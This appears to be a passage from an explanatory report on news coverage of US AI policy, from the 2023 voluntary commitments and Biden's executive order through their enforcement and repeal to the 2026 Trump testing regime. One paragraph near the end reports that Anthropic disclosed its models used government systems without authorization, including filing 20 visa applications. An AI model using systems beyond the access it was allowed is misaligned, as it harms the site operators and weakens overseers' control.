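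### Objections that the order did too little

Consumer and digital rights groups mostly welcomed the order but said it didn't go far enough. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the progressive news site Common Dreams that agencies might "do the bare minimum" and leave the order toothless. Roll Call's reporting gave her concern some support. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said NIST would probably have to double its team of AI experts to 40, and the agency didn't have the roughly $10 million needed to set up a planned safety institute.

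Seeley George also objected that the order left a "gaping hole" on law enforcement's use of AI, including facial recognition and software that predicts crime, although these tools were already producing discriminatory results. The order did tell agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in criminal justice, as Roose noted, but Seeley George wanted firm limits on how the police used the tools. Some civil rights leaders were more satisfied. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the order a critical step against biased algorithms and possibly the start of a longer path.

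Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, told Common Dreams that large technology companies were already absorbing small innovators, and it wanted the government to stop them. The Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include Apple and Google, thought by contrast that pushing the FTC to promote competition in AI markets would weaken American leadership. It also said that some requirements were poorly matched to the risks, but didn't say which ones.

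Nearly everyone wanted Congress to act, but the groups wanted different laws. Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the White House's measures were "no substitute" for agency rules and legislation. The software trade group BSA (2023), which counts Microsoft as a member, agreed that legislation was necessary. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wanted a privacy law, stronger antitrust protections and an expert regulator for the industry, while the Chamber wanted a framework that relied on industry standards.

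Like the Times, some supporters overstated the order's testing requirements. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023) praised its "premarket testing requirements", and EPIC (2023), which had found the voluntary commitments insufficient, applauded its "affirmative testing requirements".

### Whom the stories quoted

The table lists everyone the reporters quoted directly, once per story. It counts an unsigned administration statement in the July story as Biden's.

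| Story | Government | Company or trade group | Academic | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 21 | Biden | Clegg, Smith, Makanju | Barrett | None |
| Preview of the order, October 30 | Bruce Reed, Khan, Chuck Schumer | None | Kahn | None |
| Signing of the order, October 30 | Biden, Kamala Harris | Strayer, Chamber of Commerce | Sarah Kreps | None |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

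Officials and business account for 11 of the table's 14 entries. Advocacy groups have none, though Barrett, who works at a university, could arguably be counted as an advocate for pressing Congress to pass a particular kind of law. The table leaves out the "Early Days" piece, which quoted a consumer advocate, as the extract at OODA Loop shows.

Civil rights groups, unions and small AI companies do not appear in the three stories. Neither do safety advocates who wanted tighter limits on powerful models or a ban on publishing their weights. The Chamber is the only opponent of regulation included, and its quote is about two consumer agencies, not the reporting duty or presidential power.

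Deadlines explain some of this. When Sanger and Kang wrote the preview, outside groups had no text to criticize. The signing-day reporters could quote statements that NetChoice and Fight for the Future issued that day, but they also had to summarize a very long order in one article. The number of quotes also doesn't show which side a story favors. The July story quoted three company executives and Barrett, but its harshest criticism came from the reporters themselves.

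## Could the promises or the order be enforced, and what became of them?

The July 2023 story reported that government regulators would not enforce the companies' promises. Regulators did have one possible route, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could in principle have brought a similar case against a company that promised safety tests and then skipped them. But it would have had to show that the promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to consumers. The commitments were so loosely worded that the first would have been hard to show, and the FTC appears never to have tried to bring such a case.

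### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the official text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (about 76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

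The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Scores varied even more across indicators than across companies.

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-teaming that covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
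| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| A program for detecting insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, which the July reporters had used as their example of vagueness. The paper gives two averages for it, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The lower figure fits the paper's other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each. That makes 8 points of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

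A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, and too much detail about security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also thought the promise was poorly suited to some signatories that hardly develop models. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

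Watermarking scored highest, at 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or visual models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84 percent.

Nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, so the scores can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, this partly supports the July story's claim that the promises mostly described what companies were already doing.

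### How the Defense Production Act compels information

The signing-day story said the order's security mandates relied on the Defense Production Act. It didn't explain how that law compels a company to comply or what happens to one that refuses.

The order relied on section 705 of the Act rather than the better-known powers to move government orders to the front of a supplier's queue and finance production. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though general sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for a company. Even the higher fine would be trivial for a firm that spends tens of millions of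 dollars training one model, so the threat of prison and the embarrassment of a prosecution would matter more. Knowingly false reports would fall under a separate federal law against lying to the government.

Section 705 also restricts officials from publishing information that the president considers confidential. This helps explain why the order gave the public no access to the companies' findings.

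The duty to report was therefore enforceable, unlike the July promises. The cloud provisions relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison. The signing-day story mentioned only the Defense Production Act.

Critics such as Americans for Prosperity thought the order stretched the Act too far. The legal argument is that Congress wrote the Act to supply the armed forces, and that a study of industry means a survey of what firms can produce. On this view, repeated reports on the safety of future commercial products look more like regulation, which Congress had not approved. The government could reasonably reply that the Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that the Commerce Department had long used section 705 for compulsory surveys of defense-related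 industries. The government had a stronger case for asking who owned large computing clusters than for asking about safety measures, although the military does need to know whether the models it might use are reliable. No court ruled on the dispute before the order was repealed.

### The directives to agencies

Sanger and Kang wrote in their preview that some of the order's directives were "not enforceable", and gave the protection of personal data as an example. A president enforces an order to an agency by supervising the people who run it and, if necessary, dismissing them. Outsiders usually can't sue when an agency fails to complete a task, and the order, like most, stated that it created no rights enforceable in court.

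Agencies could still carry out such directives. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due so far on schedule, more than 100 by its own count. Many of these actions were reports and guidance documents, so the count is a poor measure of what changed outside the government.

Biden could not direct the FTC to write rules because Congress had made the agency independent. In 2023 the law let a president dismiss its commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty, so the White House had little leverage over them. The commission's power to make rules also came from Congress, and its rules on deceptive practices had to follow an unusually slow procedure.

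President Trump has tried to bring the FTC under his control. In 2025 he dismissed its two Democratic members and told independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. That December, an order aimed at state AI laws required the FTC to issue guidance on consumer protection law by March 11, 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in late April that the guidance was one of three overdue steps that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced.

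Federal purchasing, the other enforcement tool in Sanger and Kang's preview, is a real power that works through contracts. An agency can refuse to buy an AI product that lacks a certain safeguard, or make the safeguard a term of the sale. A supplier that breaks the term can lose the contract, and one that falsely claims to have met it can owe damages. This affects only companies that want the government's business, but most large AI companies do. Each president decides what to use the power for. Biden's budget office issued rules for buying AI in the fall of 2024, and Trump's replaced them the following April. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

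In the signing-day story, Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was the main skeptic about whether the order could be carried out. In the text reposted by Engineering Review, she said agencies would struggle to match private salaries for AI experts, and that more than a dozen privacy bills had already stalled in Congress. She said the order was calling for "a lot of action that's not likely to receive a response".

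Kang was only partly right about hiring. The White House counted more than 200 AI specialists hired by agencies by the summer of 2024, which was a response, though a small one for the whole federal government. She was right about privacy. A bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, appeared in April 2024 and died without a vote in either chamber. The advocacy group Public Citizen concluded in *Generative Influence* (2026) that Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way" by early 2026. Congress had passed one narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

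### From the first reports to the repeal

The reporting duty took effect roughly on time. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covered the start of the process on January 29, one day after the order's deadline. The Commerce Department proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers the same day but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

On September 11, 2024, the department proposed a rule to put AI developers' reports on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the department if it was training a model above the order's general threshold, or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to owners of very large computing clusters. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

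The department took comments until October 11 and never issued a final version. Sanger and Kang had predicted legal and political challenges to the new rules, and the political challenges came first. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the executive order, and Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a second order, which told officials to review the policies made under Biden's order and to suspend or undo those that conflicted with the new one.

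The government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act doesn't depend on the executive order, so a later president could still demand similar reports. Agencies also kept their chief AI officers under new rules from Trump's budget office. The order's screening system for synthetic DNA was less certain to last, because Trump told his science office in May 2025 to revise or replace it.

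The voluntary commitments also survived the repeal, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. They outlasted the executive order even though they had less legal force, but by then nobody in the government was pressing companies to keep them.

### What the companies asked for next

In March 2025, The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* described the industry's change of position. Kang probably wrote it, although a repost of its opening has no byline. According to the story, technology leaders had for about two years taken the unusual step of asking Washington to regulate them. After Trump's election, some reversed course. Meta, Google, OpenAI and others asked the administration to block state AI laws and to declare that they could legally train models on copyrighted material.

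*AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*, a summary of the story by the Israeli technology site CTech, describes a 15-page document in which OpenAI urged the federal government to prevent states from regulating AI. OpenAI also argued that Chinese developers would win if American companies lost access to copyrighted data.

The July 2023 story suggested that the companies may have wanted to forestall laws, and by 2025 several of them were plainly trying to forestall state laws. That doesn't prove they had that aim when they signed, because a new president had since changed what they could hope to get. They also had a consistent commercial reason to prefer one federal policy to many state laws.

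Kang was the sole author of *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants* (Kang, 2025), according to the byline on a blog's repost. She reported on December 28 that the biggest technology companies had "gotten almost everything they wanted" from Trump, including looser limits on chip exports, faster approval of data centers and the December order against state AI laws. She wrote that they could continue developing AI "largely unfettered". The story doesn't mention the 2023 commitments or Biden's order, but it shows how little the companies then had to fear from Washington. It also gives critics much more space than the 2023 stories did, quoting two advocacy groups, two conservative policy experts and a mother whose daughter had died by suicide.

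Kang also reported that in July, Republicans had overwhelmingly rejected an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. Because Trump did by executive order what Congress had refused to do, his policy was as easy to repeal as Biden's.

### The return of government testing

The Trump administration began moving back toward government testing in 2026. On May 5 it announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers would give the Commerce Department's testing center access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. A draft executive order went further and asked for 90 days of early access. The White House shelved it after the industry complained of overregulation, and the version Trump signed on June 2 asked for about a month, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

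The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this process to create mandatory licensing or approval before release.

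Apart from their legal force, the two presidents' systems differ in how they select models and what they give the government. Biden's order selected models mainly by the computation used to train them and required developers to submit reports. Trump's system selects them by measured skill, which is a more direct guide to danger, and offers the government access to the model itself, which is better evidence than a company's own report. But the test covers only cyberattacks, and a developer can decline to take part.

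Advocates of stricter safety rules still welcomed the change. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that it was "an immense shift" from an administration that had rejected AI safety as a concern.

The proposed vetting had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). They felt this way even though Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and Trump's vetting was not. The likely reason is that a company can plan for a known duty to file reports more easily than for a demand that might arrive at any time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of interventions at particular companies, with few published standards and little guidance on what the administration expected. Many of the same companies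 had welcomed the repeal of Biden's rules, so the complaint doesn't mean that executives had come to like those rules for their own sake.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the voluntary reviews would exclude cheaper models with openly available weights. Such models may be less capable, but they cannot be withdrawn once released. The administration finalized the framework that month but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

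On September 29, six AI companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves". The July 2023 reporters had used nearly the same words, "self-policing", as a criticism.

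Ten days later the administration took a stricter tone. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorization, including by submitting 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Biden's reporting duty was based on a statute and carried a possible prison sentence, so the 2023 order was the stronger measure, even though the 2026 statement used tougher language. One of the force's co-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, an agency that Biden could only encourage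 to act.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

Much of this depends on a small Commerce Department office that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's administration kept the office and renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in November (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It also lacks a permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

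The center's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Outsiders will struggle to judge who is right while the center publishes nothing. The administration has also not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their September promises.
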